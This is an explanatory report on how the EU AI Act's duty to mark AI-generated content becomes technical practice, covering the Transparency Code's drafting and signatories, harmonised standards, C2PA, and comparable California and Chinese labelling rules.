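# How AI labs turn legal transparency duties into technical standards

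## What transparency laws ask for and who may fill in the details

AI transparency laws require companies to disclose facts about their AI systems, such as that software made a picture or what kinds of data went into a model. Legislators write these duties in general terms, so a company that wants to comply has to turn them into something an engineer can build, such as a file format, a form with fixed fields, or a maximum error rate for a detector. The main current example is the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its Article 50(2) requires the makers of generative AI to mark what their systems produce.

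The provision has three sentences in the consolidated text, which the European Commission's *Article 50* reproduces. The first requires providers, meaning the companies that develop AI systems and place them on the market, to ensure that any synthetic audio, images, video or text their systems generate is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". The second requires the technical solutions to be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is ...", with allowance for the type of content, the costs and the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The third makes exceptions, including one for systems that only assist with standard editing.

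Article 50(2) does not specify a file format, a watermarking method, an error rate or a test for companies or authorities to check whether a system complies.

### What an engineer would still need to know

The most basic gap concerns which outputs need a mark. The article's wording supports more than one answer on whether translations, summaries and program code count as synthetic text. In guidelines of 20 July, the European Commission (2026) said that summaries need a mark but translations and source code do not. The exemption for translations was new in the final version, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's overview *EU AI Act* (2026). The answer for translation products therefore changed between the May draft and July, while the wording of the duty stayed the same.

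The term "machine-readable" also leaves open which kind of mark to use. It covers both metadata stored in a file and a watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the content itself. The Act's explanatory preamble mentions both, along with logs and digital fingerprints. A screenshot doesn't keep the file's metadata, but it may keep a watermark in the pixels. The European Commission accepts a single technique or a combination, provided that the whole arrangement meets the four requirements.

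How much damage a mark must survive depends on how "robust" is defined. The Commission defines robustness as accuracy under varying conditions, "covering both common alterations and adversarial attacks", but doesn't list the alterations or say what share of marks must survive them. An image might be cropped once, or it might be cropped, heavily compressed and photographed from a screen. Someone has to choose which alterations and attacks to test before a robustness score means anything, and a lab that chooses mild ones will get a high score.

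The European Commission interprets "detectable" to mean that, for every mark, the provider must make a means of detection available to the people who may come across the content. A mark that only the provider's own staff could read would not qualify. The Commission also defines interoperability as detection that works whichever technique a provider has used. This matters because a person looking at a suspicious picture does not usually know whose system made it, and so does not know whose detector to try.

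Article 50(5) adds that people must receive the information clearly, and no later than their first interaction or exposure. For machine-readable marks, the Commission interprets "first exposure" as the moment when someone who wants to verify a piece of content opens the detector. On that reading, the provider has complied even if a person scrolls past a synthetic video without checking it and so learns nothing from the mark.

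The last detail is the permissible rate of error. The Commission defines reliability as the ability to tell a system's output from other content in "nominal conditions", roughly meaning before anyone has tampered with it, but the definition includes no number. Small differences in the false positive rate, the share of unmarked content that a detector wrongly reports as marked, have large effects at scale. A detector run over a million unmarked photographs would wrongly flag 10,000 of them at a rate of 1%, and 100 at a rate of 0.01%. For a given detector, a stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more genuine marks. A newspaper checking pictures from readers and a platform scanning every upload might reasonably want different thresholds.

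### Why the duty moves with industry practice

The qualifiers in the second sentence of Article 50(2) apply to all four adjectives and considerably limit what the law requires. The European Commission explains that a solution is technically feasible if providers can implement it with currently available technology and engineering methods. Providers do not have to use a technique that nobody has yet developed or brought to market. The test is objective, so a company cannot argue that its own engineers are too few or too inexperienced.

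Cost matters less than it seems on a first reading. The Commission allows it to be considered where the expense would be out of proportion to a small gain. It gives the example of a car's built-in navigation system, where simple metadata may be enough because the output cannot leave the vehicle. Faegre Drinker concludes that cost alone does not exempt anyone.

The state of the art is the qualifier that changes over time. The European Commission describes it as a stage of technical capability based on consolidated findings and accepted by practitioners as good practice. Experimental research is not included. Providers must also keep adapting their marking and detection as the technology develops.

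Suppose one lab builds a watermark that survives cropping and compression, and licenses it to others. At first, a competitor can argue that the method is too new to count as accepted practice. Once several large providers use it, that argument weakens, and the competitor may have to match them even though the law has not changed. But as long as nobody offers a durable watermark for short passages of text, a provider without one has a good defence, and the duty requires little for such text. Faegre Drinker notes that robust solutions remain limited, especially for text, and that the final guidelines do not fully resolve what follows from this.

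Industry does not decide the matter alone. Feasibility depends on what is available, whether or not companies have adopted it, so a provider could not easily dismiss a working product because its competitors also ignore it. In a dispute, authorities and courts will decide what the state of the art was. But they will need evidence of what works, and the companies that build the marks probably hold much of it.

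### Who owes the duties, and who enforces them

The AI Act divides its transparency duties between providers and deployers. The German regulator Bundesnetzagentur sets out the legal definitions on its website. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, whether or not it charges money. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that sells an image generator is a provider, and an advertising agency that makes a campaign with it is a deployer. One company can be both. According to the European Commission's Q&A page *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a private person who makes a fake video for fun is neither, but someone who regularly earns money from such videos is a deployer. The Act also covers providers outside the EU if people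 in the EU use their systems' output.

Article 50(4) separately requires deployers to disclose deep fakes, which are AI-made or AI-altered images, sound or video that resemble real people, places or events and would wrongly pass as authentic. Deployers must also disclose AI-written text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a human has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. For an evidently artistic or satirical work, a disclosure that does not spoil the work is enough. The European Commission adds that people must be able to notice the disclosure without any tool, so the deployer needs a visible label or an audible equivalent and cannot rely on the provider's machine-readable mark alone.

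National market surveillance authorities, which police product rules in each member state, do most of the enforcing. The European Commission describes its AI Office's role as limited, which is misleading for the largest labs. Under the amended Article 75 (on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legislation), the AI Office has sole competence, with some exceptions, over systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. The same applies to systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. The AI Office is therefore normally responsible for a lab's chatbot that runs on the lab's own model, while a start-up that builds on somebody else's model generally answers to a national authority.

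The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the version of the penalty rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.5 billion. For small and medium-sized firms, and firms in the next size category, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a start-up with a turnover of €10 million risks at most €300,000. Under the new Article 75b on EUR-Lex, the AI Office can also settle a case by making commitments offered by the company binding. Such a settlement could set technical details for a single provider that no general document contains.

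### The timetable

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July. Lawyers usually call it the Digital Omnibus on AI or the AI Omnibus. It was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The amendment gave providers of generative systems already on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), which requires them to mark their systems' output. Deployers and providers of new systems received no extension.

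The Commission had proposed a six-month grace period ending on 2 February 2027, according to the law firm CMS's page *Digital omnibus on AI*. Parliament and the Council, the chamber of member-state governments, shortened it by two months, as SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* reports. The period expired on 2 December 2026, as Jarovsky (2026) noted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a newsletter issue on AI law.

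The February date still appears in the EU Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content (the Transparency Code), published on 10 June 2026. According to Faegre Drinker, the code gives the companies that sign it until 2 February 2027 to put interoperability solutions for watermark detection in place. The law requires interoperability from August, or December for older systems, so the voluntary code sets a later date for part of a legal requirement. Presumably the law allows this because it requires interoperability only "as far as this is technically feasible".

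### Where the missing detail can come from

Six kinds of source can supply what Article 50(2) leaves out, and they differ in who writes them.

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and that the EU then cites in its Official Journal. A company that follows one gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume it meets the duty the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, names CEN and CENELEC as the lead bodies drafting standards for the AI Act. Their work concentrates on high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's July guidelines still described harmonised standards for detection as forthcoming.

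A Commission specification is a set of common rules that the Commission adopts in an implementing act, a form of secondary legislation. The Commission may adopt one for marking and labelling under Article 50(7) only if it finds the relevant code of practice inadequate. In July 2026 it found the Transparency Code adequate, so for now it has no reason to use this power.

A code of practice is a voluntary set of commitments that companies can sign and cite as evidence of compliance, though it carries no presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, independent experts drafted the Transparency Code in a process that the AI Office facilitated. For signatories, meaning companies that sign, supervisors will focus on whether they keep to the code.

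Commission guidelines set out how the Commission interprets the law. They are not binding, but Faegre Drinker expects national authorities to use them as their main reference. The guidelines allow a provider to rely on one marking technique if it meets all four requirements, but the code generally calls for two, signed metadata and a watermark. This is because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, concluded that no single technique currently meets all four requirements. The option to use one technique is therefore of little use at present for most kinds of content.

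A consortium specification is a technical document that companies agree on among themselves. The leading specification for marking comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, and describes cryptographically signed records of a file's origin. Article 50 does not mention it, but the European Commission lets providers use a third party's marking solution, including an open standard, as long as they remain responsible for the result.

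A lab relies on its own interpretation where the other sources give no answer or where it prefers not to follow them. A provider that does not adhere to the code must show by other adequate means that it complies, and the European Commission warns that such a provider may receive more requests for information.

Many of these decisions end up as defaults, the settings a system uses when nobody changes them. For instance, a lab that supplies a text model to other businesses might ship it with watermarking either on or off and let customers change the setting. The lab then decides for every customer who never does. The same problem of general words and missing values arises with duties to document AI models, to publish safety frameworks, and with the older duty to tell people how their personal data is used under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

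## Choosing a route: formal standard, code of practice or the lab's own reading

A lab that wants certainty about a legal duty would normally look for a harmonised standard, because it carries a presumption of conformity under Article 40(1) of the AI Act (reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*). The European Commission says this presumption shifts the burden of proof from the company to the authority.

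This protection does not extend to marking. Article 40(1) covers high-risk AI systems, for the requirements in Chapter III, and general-purpose AI models, for the duties in Chapter V. The marking duty is in Article 50, which is part of Chapter IV. If a European standards body published a watermarking standard, a lab could use it as evidence of good practice, but on the wording of Article 40 the standard would not shift the burden of proof.

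Article 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself if it has requested a harmonised standard and the standards bodies have refused, run late or delivered something inadequate. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Official Journal must also have cited no suitable standard and be unlikely to cite one within a reasonable period. Companies that follow common specifications are presumed to comply, as with harmonised standards, under the paragraph in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 41*. But the official text in the European Commission's *Article 41* limits the power to the same high-risk and general-purpose duties that harmonised standards cover, which excludes marking. For marking, the Commission has only its separate power under Article 50(7), which it cannot use while it considers the Transparency Code adequate.

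That leaves the code and the lab's own method. The Commission found the code adequate on 8 July 2026 and the AI Board followed on 9 July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Signatories can therefore rely on it throughout the EU, whichever authority supervises them. Reed Smith notes that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Authorities can still investigate signatories, though they may reduce a fine because of adherence.

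Suppose a lab signs the code and carries out every measure in it, but its watermark disappears whenever users upload pictures to a popular platform. An authority could still find that the watermark is not robust, though the lab's adherence to the code would count in its favour and perhaps lower the penalty.

A lab can stay outside the code without breaking any rule. However, according to the European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content*, it may have to carry out a gap analysis, which means comparing its own measures with those in the code. The lab will probably have to justify each difference between its method and the signatories', so in practice the voluntary code becomes the benchmark for all labs.

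The adequacy finding means that companies can rely on the code, but no one has to follow it. The European Commission could go further and approve the code through an implementing act, which would give it what the Commission calls "general validity" within the EU.

### Why the formal standards were late

CEN and CENELEC are private bodies. Their members are 34 national standards organisations (Euronews, 2025). In June 2021 they set up Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to write standards for AI. Experts apply to join it through a national standards organisation.

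The work begins when the Commission sends a standardisation request listing the legal requirements the standards should cover. Experts in the committee's working groups then write drafts. Each finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through the national members, and the members normally hold a formal vote before ratification. The Commission then reviews the text and decides whether to cite it in the Official Journal, and the standard creates no presumption of conformity until it is cited.

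The European Commission follows the drafting closely but does not write the text. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that seven of its officials were observers in JTC 21, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. The observers attend meetings, explain the law and point out problems early, but they cannot vote.

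The first request dates from 2023, before the EU had adopted the AI Act, and the Commission replaced it with an amended version in 2025. CEN and CENELEC were due to finish by August 2025, but by April, according to Euronews, they were talking about 2026. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Article 50(2) raises a similar problem with detail, because somebody has to decide how exact a requirement must be for a company to test itself against it.

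JTC 21 had to write a new standard for the Act's rules on quality management. The obvious existing candidate was ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, but the European Commission rejected it because its concept of risk and overall purpose differ from the Act's.

In October 2025 the two organisations adopted emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small drafting group of already active experts that would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The measures also let a standard skip the formal vote if the public enquiry went well. The target was the last quarter of 2026. Both shortcuts save time but reduce participation, since fewer people write the final text and the national members may lose their last vote on it.

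CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents EN 18286 as the first published standard in support of the AI Act. The standard sets out how providers should set up and maintain a quality management system. According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the presumption of conformity became available on 14 October, when the Official Journal published the Commission's decision citing it. The delay had already affected the law. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, names late standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected.

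None of this work supplies a specification for marking. The request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43, which all concern high-risk systems. One of the ten subjects on the European Commission's list, "transparency and information provisions for users", refers to the information that must accompany a high-risk system, such as a tool for sorting job applications, not to marks on generated pictures. The Commission's July guidelines describe harmonised standards for detection as forthcoming, but the usual procedure would first require a new or wider request.

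International standards do not currently fill the gap. ISO/IEC 12792, published in 2025, is a taxonomy of transparency that gives organisations a common vocabulary for deciding what to tell different audiences about an AI system, including its purpose, data and limitations. A lab could use it to organise its documentation, but it does not contain a method for marking a file.

The ISO version of the C2PA specification is closer to what a marking engineer needs. ISO 22144, still a draft in 2025, would make the consortium's format for signed origin records an international standard. Publication would help a lab argue that the format belongs to the generally acknowledged state of the art, but it would not create a presumption of conformity. European bodies can adopt an ISO standard in full, but the Commission would still have to cite it, and Article 40 does not cover marking in any case.

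### The objection that private bodies write public law

Some critics object less to the delay than to private organisations writing harmonised standards largely out of public view, even though these standards can determine in practice whether a product is lawful. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, took this objection to the Ombudsman in July 2025.

Its case relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. *James Elliott Construction* (2016) arose from an Irish dispute over defective stone in a building. The court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law even though a private body wrote it, and pointed to the Commission's duty to monitor the process in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two non-profits wanted free access to harmonised standards, which standards bodies normally sell. The court found an overriding public interest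 in disclosing them, because people should be able to read the law that affects them.

Corporate Europe Observatory argued that the same principles should apply while the experts are still writing. It asked for public minutes, a list of the experts' employers, disclosure of consultants' clients, and rules on balanced membership like those for the Commission's own expert groups. It claimed that large technology companies dominate JTC 21.

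Under CEN and CENELEC's rules, working documents should not leave the bodies involved, and their code of conduct restricts what participants can reveal about who else took part. The Commission can see the list of members, but it shows only which national organisation appointed each expert.

This makes the charge of dominance hard to check. The European Commission cites a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. That is some evidence against the charge, but it depends heavily on the "independents". An outsider cannot tell whose interests an independent consultant represents without knowing who pays them. The headcount also does not show which experts have time to write the drafts.

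Groups outside industry hold some influential positions. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, leads the working group on risk and quality management. The European Trade Union Confederation chairs the group on inclusiveness, and the consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group. The EU helps to pay for this, with grants to ANEC averaging €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, not just AI. These organisations still complain about the length of the process and the cost of taking part.

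The European Commission's main reply is that the work needs people who understand how the technology behaves, and many of them work in industry. Members of the Commission's own expert groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission argues that applying this rule to JTC 21 would shut out the companies that build AI systems. It adds that drafts do not become EU law until they are cited in the Official Journal, so the 2024 judgment gives nobody a right to see them. It also argues that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

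Companies' expertise is a good reason to let them help write standards, but a much weaker reason to conceal which companies take part, since engineers know just as much when the public knows who employs them. The Commission says it has enough expertise to review the finished standards. Its checklist covers whether a text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people can reproduce the tests. So the claim is only that regulators could not easily write a standard without industry, not that they know too little to judge one.

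The law on draft standards remains unsettled. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* noted that the court had ruled on finished standards and had taken no position on minutes or lists of participants. The inquiry closed on 25 November. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found that the Commission had committed no maladministration and that its review of the standards was meaningful. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness.

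For marking, the objection is stronger against industry specifications than against formal standards. JTC 21 works from a public request, with officials present, and holds a public enquiry before a standard is finished. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a cited standard. The C2PA specification has no such procedure, and the consortium's members can revise it when they choose. The Commission can decide how much weight to give the specification, but it has no formal role in writing it.

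### The decision to sign

No formal standard is expected, so a lab has to decide whether to sign the Transparency Code. The paperwork is simple, since a senior executive completes a form and the company can later withdraw by letter, but meeting the commitments is demanding. A company can sign the section for providers, the section for deployers, or both, but the European Commission does not let it pick individual commitments within a section.

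A lab that has a durable image watermark but no signed metadata would generally have to add the metadata if it signed the code. If it didn't sign, it could skip that work, but it would have to defend its single technique to an authority against the stated view of the Commission and the AI Board. For most large labs, not signing looks worse, especially if they already produce both kinds of mark.

Signatories would also take part in two task forces that the European Commission planned for September 2026, where they would share good practice, comment on how the measures work and advance the state of the art. The duty in Article 50(2) changes with the state of the art, so the companies in these groups can influence what the law later requires of competitors outside them.

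Signing the code also carries a risk, because the authority can use the commitments as a checklist against a signatory that misses one, while a non-signatory faces a vaguer test. A small company may still prefer the checklist because it can't afford lawyers to argue over the vaguer test.

About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July. On 18 November 2026 the European Commission listed 266 signatories, of which 103 had signed the provider section and 219 the deployer section, so 56 had signed both. Signatories of the provider section include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and the image-model company Black Forest Labs, as well as Lufthansa and the Barcelona Provincial Council. Firms that sell marking or detection tools can also sign this section, so 103 is not a count of companies with generative models, and it is a poor guide to the share of AI output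 that the code covers.

Several large companies do not appear in either section, including Amazon, Apple, IBM, xAI, Adobe, Midjourney, the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs, and the Chinese developers Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek. A missing company may still be deciding, or may have chosen to show compliance in another way, so its absence does not prove that it refused. Companies that are missing may still mark their output. Adobe helped to found C2PA, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) lists Apple and ElevenLabs among the companies working with Google on its SynthID watermark.

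Amazon's and IBM's absence is more noticeable because both signed the earlier GPAI Code, the voluntary code for general-purpose AI models, in 2025. *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (Kroet) lists them among its first 26 signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it had to show by other means that it met the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the GPAI Code in 2025, saying that it restricted innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", but signed the Transparency Code a year later. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch presents the signature as a continuation of the approach to labelling AI content that Meta announced in February 2024, and of its membership of C2PA.

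The difference between the two codes probably explains much of Meta's change of position. The GPAI Code included commitments on copyright and on safety and security, which could constrain how a company trains and releases its models. The Transparency Code mostly concerns what happens to the models' output, and Meta was already helping to develop the technology involved. If so, Meta signed because the code's commitments were closer to its own plans, not because it had become friendlier to regulation in general.

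Both Meta and Google attached reservations. Reinisch warned that a growing array of labels could overwhelm people and complicate compliance. Massin wrote that more regulation while the technology is still changing could work against Europe's aims for competitiveness. Both companies have an interest in lighter rules, though the worry about too many labels does not depend on that interest. They also said they would work with regulators as the code takes effect, which gives them a chance to raise these points again.

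### Laws that fix more of the detail themselves

Legislators can specify the contents of a mark more closely. The California AI Transparency Act, which took effect in the same week as Article 50, lists what a hidden disclosure must convey: the provider's name, the AI system's name and version, the time and date when the system created or altered the content, and a unique identifier. An engineer could quickly design a database table from this list. The provider can put these details in the file or link to a permanent web page that holds them.

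The scope is narrower than in Europe. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, the Act applies to generative systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than one million monthly visitors or users. It covers images, video and audio but not text. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts separately, so a violation lasting 30 days could cost $150,000.

California's statute settles what the disclosure must contain, but a lab still has to look to industry practice for the hardest engineering questions: which file format to use and how much damage the disclosure should survive. The statute requires the disclosure to be consistent with widely accepted industry standards and, to the extent technically feasible, permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove. Those qualifiers closely resemble the European ones.

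China's rules are more detailed. The Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, which four government agencies issued in March 2025, have applied since 1 September that year. They require visible labels in many situations where the public might be misled, and hidden labels in the metadata of generated files. The hidden label must state that the content is synthetic, identify the service provider by name or code, and include a reference number for the content.

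A mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025, took effect on the same day and sets values that European law leaves open. The text of a visible label on an image must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side, or 54 pixels for a 1,920 by 1,080 image. A label on a video must stay on screen for at least two seconds. For audio, a provider can use a spoken notice or a rhythm that matches the letters "AI" in Morse code. The standard also prescribes how to write the metadata, so every provider in China uses the same fields.

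A provider in China therefore has less to interpret, and an inspector can check a label by measuring it. But a company that designs a better layout can't use it until the authorities change the standard. A lab that serves both China and Europe will probably have to write two records into the same file, one in the Chinese format and one in C2PA's. The Chinese measures encourage hidden watermarks but don't require them, so a screenshot that loses the metadata may keep only the visible label, which can be cropped out.

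## Writing the code of practice: who took part and what changed between drafts

Six independent experts wrote the Transparency Code, the closest European equivalent to China's labelling standard. The European Commission says its AI Office appointed them to lead the drafting. Kalina Bontcheva chaired the working group on marking and detection, with Dino Pedreschi and Christian Riess as vice-chairs. Anja Bechmann chaired the group on visible labels, with Giovanni De Gregorio and Madalina Botan as vice-chairs.

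### How the drafting worked

The AI Office found participants through a public call. According to the European Commission, eligible participants included providers of generative AI systems, developers of marking and detection tools, associations of deployers, civil society organisations and academics. The office also invited observers who did not meet the criteria but had relevant expertise. Participants and observers could attend the same plenary sessions, working group meetings and technical workshops.

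The Commission puts the number of participants at "over 187", but this figure probably counts written submissions to a public consultation. *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, reports 187 such submissions and describes the participants only as "hundreds". An organisation could answer the consultation without joining a working group.

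The process started in September 2025, and the AI Office selected the chairs in October. The European Commission's *First working groups convened to advance Code of Practice* (2025) describes three workshops on 17 and 18 November, which covered the feasibility of marking techniques, interoperability, and the risk that too many labels would tire people. The experts published their first draft on 17 December and acknowledged that they had not had time to write detailed proposals on every issue. Participants had until 23 January to comment, a period of 37 days that included the Christmas holidays.

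Five more meetings and workshops followed in January. On 4 February the drafters presented their progress to members of the European Parliament. They published the second draft on 5 March, with comments due by 30 March, as MLex's *GenAI developers see second iteration of EU code of practice* (2026) reports. According to the European Commission (2026), the member states' representatives on the AI Board discussed that draft with the chairs, and the third round of workshops took place between 16 and 27 March. The final text came out on 10 June.

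Participants could read both drafts in full, answer the experts' questions, speak at workshops and send written comments through an online survey. The Commission published the minutes of the November workshops and a list of participants. Only registered participants and observers could answer the surveys on the drafts, although the experts said they also tried to examine comments from others. Participants could not decide anything, and Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that consensus might not be possible on every point and that they had tried to balance conflicting views.

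The definitions and exceptions were never open to participants because the Commission kept them for its own guidelines, which it was writing at the same time. In December the experts asked participants for feasible ways to mark AI-generated software code. The answers mattered little because the Commission's guidelines in July exempted source code from marking.

The experts described the March draft as the last before the final code, but the final code contains several values that were in neither public draft. These include the 200-token threshold for watermarking plain text, the February 2027 date for interoperable detection, and the limit of one million monthly users, below which a provider may charge heavy users of its detector. Participants may have discussed these values at the March workshops, but nobody could comment on them as part of a published draft.

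### What changed between the drafts

The table compares the section for providers across the two drafts by Bontcheva and colleagues and the final text published by the European Commission. A "layer" is one kind of machine-readable mark, such as signed metadata or a watermark.

| Subject | First draft, 17 December 2025 | Second draft, 5 March 2026 | Final text, 10 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers of marking | Multiple layers, number not stated | At least two layers, plus a second, publicly readable watermark for audio, images and video | Two layers for audio, images, video and text in files such as PDFs; one for plain text and for some closed products |
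| Plain text | Watermark, plus a signed certificate of origin | Watermark, except for very short text; certificate encouraged | Watermark above 200 tokens; no certificate |
| Fingerprinting and logging | Required "where necessary" to make up for weak marks | Optional | Optional, and not sufficient alone |
| Companies that supply models | Must mark output at model level and provide a detector | Encouraged to do both | Encouraged to do both |
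| Open-weight models | Must carry a mark encoded in the weights during training | No such duty | No such duty |
| Forensic detection (without a mark) | Required of model providers, as an alternative to fingerprinting or logging | Optional | Optional; technique "not deemed mature enough" |
| Shared verifiers | Work towards a shared verifier, or encode in the output how to check it | Help build a shared register and a common detection interface | Choose at least one of four interoperability routes by February 2027 |
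| Content of metadata | Origin, the system's signature and the type of operation | Whether AI generated or altered the content, an identifier and a route to the detector | Whether AI generated or altered the content; names of system and provider encouraged |
| Editing history | Record AI and human steps where feasible | Optional | Optional |
| Visible-label function | Required, and on by default | Encouraged | Encouraged |
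| Outside marking tools | Allowed if they comply with the code | Allowed only if the supplier has joined the code and shown compliance | Allowed; the signatory stays responsible |
| Proof for an alternative technique | Not specified | Independently verified benchmarks | Recognised benchmarks, or documented internal tests until these exist |
| "Will", "encouraged", "may" | No definitions | No definitions | "Will" is mandatory, "encouraged" is optional but recommended, "may" is optional or leaves a choice of method |

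Most of the duties that became optional did so between December and March. Bontcheva and colleagues explain that they made elements voluntary where these went beyond the AI Act's obligations. This explanation fits some of the changes well. Article 50(2) binds providers of AI systems, so a duty on a company that supplies only the underlying model had a weak legal basis. Article 50(4) makes deployers responsible for disclosing deep fakes, which is a good reason not to require providers to build a labelling function.

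The explanation is less convincing for fingerprinting and logging. A fingerprint is a short description of a file that lets a provider recognise an altered copy, while a log stores the output itself, usually text. The Act's preamble mentions both as possible techniques, so the experts could arguably have kept a duty to use them where other marks failed. The second draft also lists privacy, security, scale and cost as reasons for caution, and these may have mattered more than the scope of the Act.

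The change for model suppliers moves work from large labs to their customers. Suppose a start-up builds an image app on another company's model. Under the first draft, a signatory that supplied the model would have provided the marking and a detector before releasing the model. Under the final text, the start-up is responsible for marking the images and has to find its own method if the model doesn't come with one. The final code still encourages labs to mark at model level because this makes compliance easier for companies that build on their models.

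Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also posed a technical problem. According to the first draft's glossary, a mark built into such a model has limited security because the watermarking key must come with the model, at least implicitly. An attacker who has the model therefore has a good starting point for removing or copying the mark.

The visible-label function is the clearest example of a default that the final code dropped. Under the December draft, tools would have offered deployers a label on each relevant output, switched on by default. The final code lets providers decide whether to offer the function and users decide whether to apply it.

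The final metadata rule requires providers to record only whether AI generated or altered the content, and to sign and timestamp that record. California already requires a longer record for images, video and audio, which limits how much work this saves a large lab. A lab subject to both laws might as well use the longer record everywhere.

Between March and June the experts mostly gave signatories more choice of method. The second draft would have required two watermarks in every image, a secure one to show that AI had made it and a publicly readable one to identify which detector to use. In the final text the public signal is only one of four ways to make detection interoperable. The experts also dropped the rule that signatories could buy marking technology only from suppliers that had joined the code. That rule would have put strong pressure on specialist firms to sign.

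Plain text was also a problem in the March draft, which called for at least two layers of marking on all output. Text copied from a chat window cannot carry metadata, and the draft only encouraged the signed certificate that might have served as a second layer. The final version accepts a watermark alone for plain text.

Some changes made the code stronger. The European Commission's final text bars signatories from selling or promoting tools for circumventing marks. Their marks should survive printing and scanning, or filming from a screen, as far as is technically feasible. When a signatory replaces a detector, the new one must still recognise older marks. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers get free access with unlimited requests. The earlier drafts contained none of these provisions in this form. However, none of the three versions sets a maximum error rate, so the experts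 left that value to the companies and, in a dispute, to the authorities.

Compliance teams can use the definitions of "will", "encouraged" and "may" to work out which measures an authority will check. The code describes every "will" measure as necessary for a signatory to comply with Article 50(2) and (5). Read literally, this means a signatory that misses one breaks the law, though a court might well reject that reading because a voluntary code cannot extend the Act. The code also states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so even a signatory that carries out every measure may be breaking the law.

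### Who asked for the changes

A company's request followed by a matching change is not enough to show that the company influenced the draft, because the experts drafting the code may have reached the same conclusion independently or been responding to other participants. Better evidence would be an acknowledgement from the experts, or distinctive wording that appears in the company's submission and later in the code.

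Bontcheva and colleagues, who drafted the Transparency Code, acknowledge influence on it only in general terms. They say the second draft includes feedback from hundreds of participants and observers, contributions from member states, and input from members of the European Parliament, but they do not attribute any change to a particular organisation. The final text has no such introductory statement, so it does not explain why the public watermark became optional or where the 200-token threshold came from.

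The changes went in the direction industry wanted, and the European Commission (2026) itself presented the second draft as more flexible and less burdensome. CADE's *EU AI transparency code enters final drafting stage* describes the third round of meetings, in which industry participants objected to compliance burdens and overly prescriptive rules, while civil society groups and researchers asked for stronger safeguards and clearer disclosure. These meetings took place after the experts had already removed most of the contested duties from the second draft, so they could have affected the final text but cannot explain the earlier changes.

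Companies within the industry also had opposing interests. CADE reports that smaller providers worried about the cost of complex watermarking and detection systems. The duty on model suppliers would have reduced that cost for many of them by letting them use marks and detectors that came with the model. Removing the duty helped the large labs and probably hurt some smaller firms. Even if the experts were simply following industry's wishes, they had to choose between those two groups.

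The consortium behind C2PA had little to gain from changes between drafts. Both drafts and the final text require digitally signed metadata, which C2PA's specification provides, though none of the measures names C2PA. According to the final code, standards or best practices for interoperability already exist for signed metadata but not for the other techniques. That statement benefits C2PA's members, but it also describes the technology fairly, so it is weak evidence of lobbying.

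### The dispute over the GPAI Code

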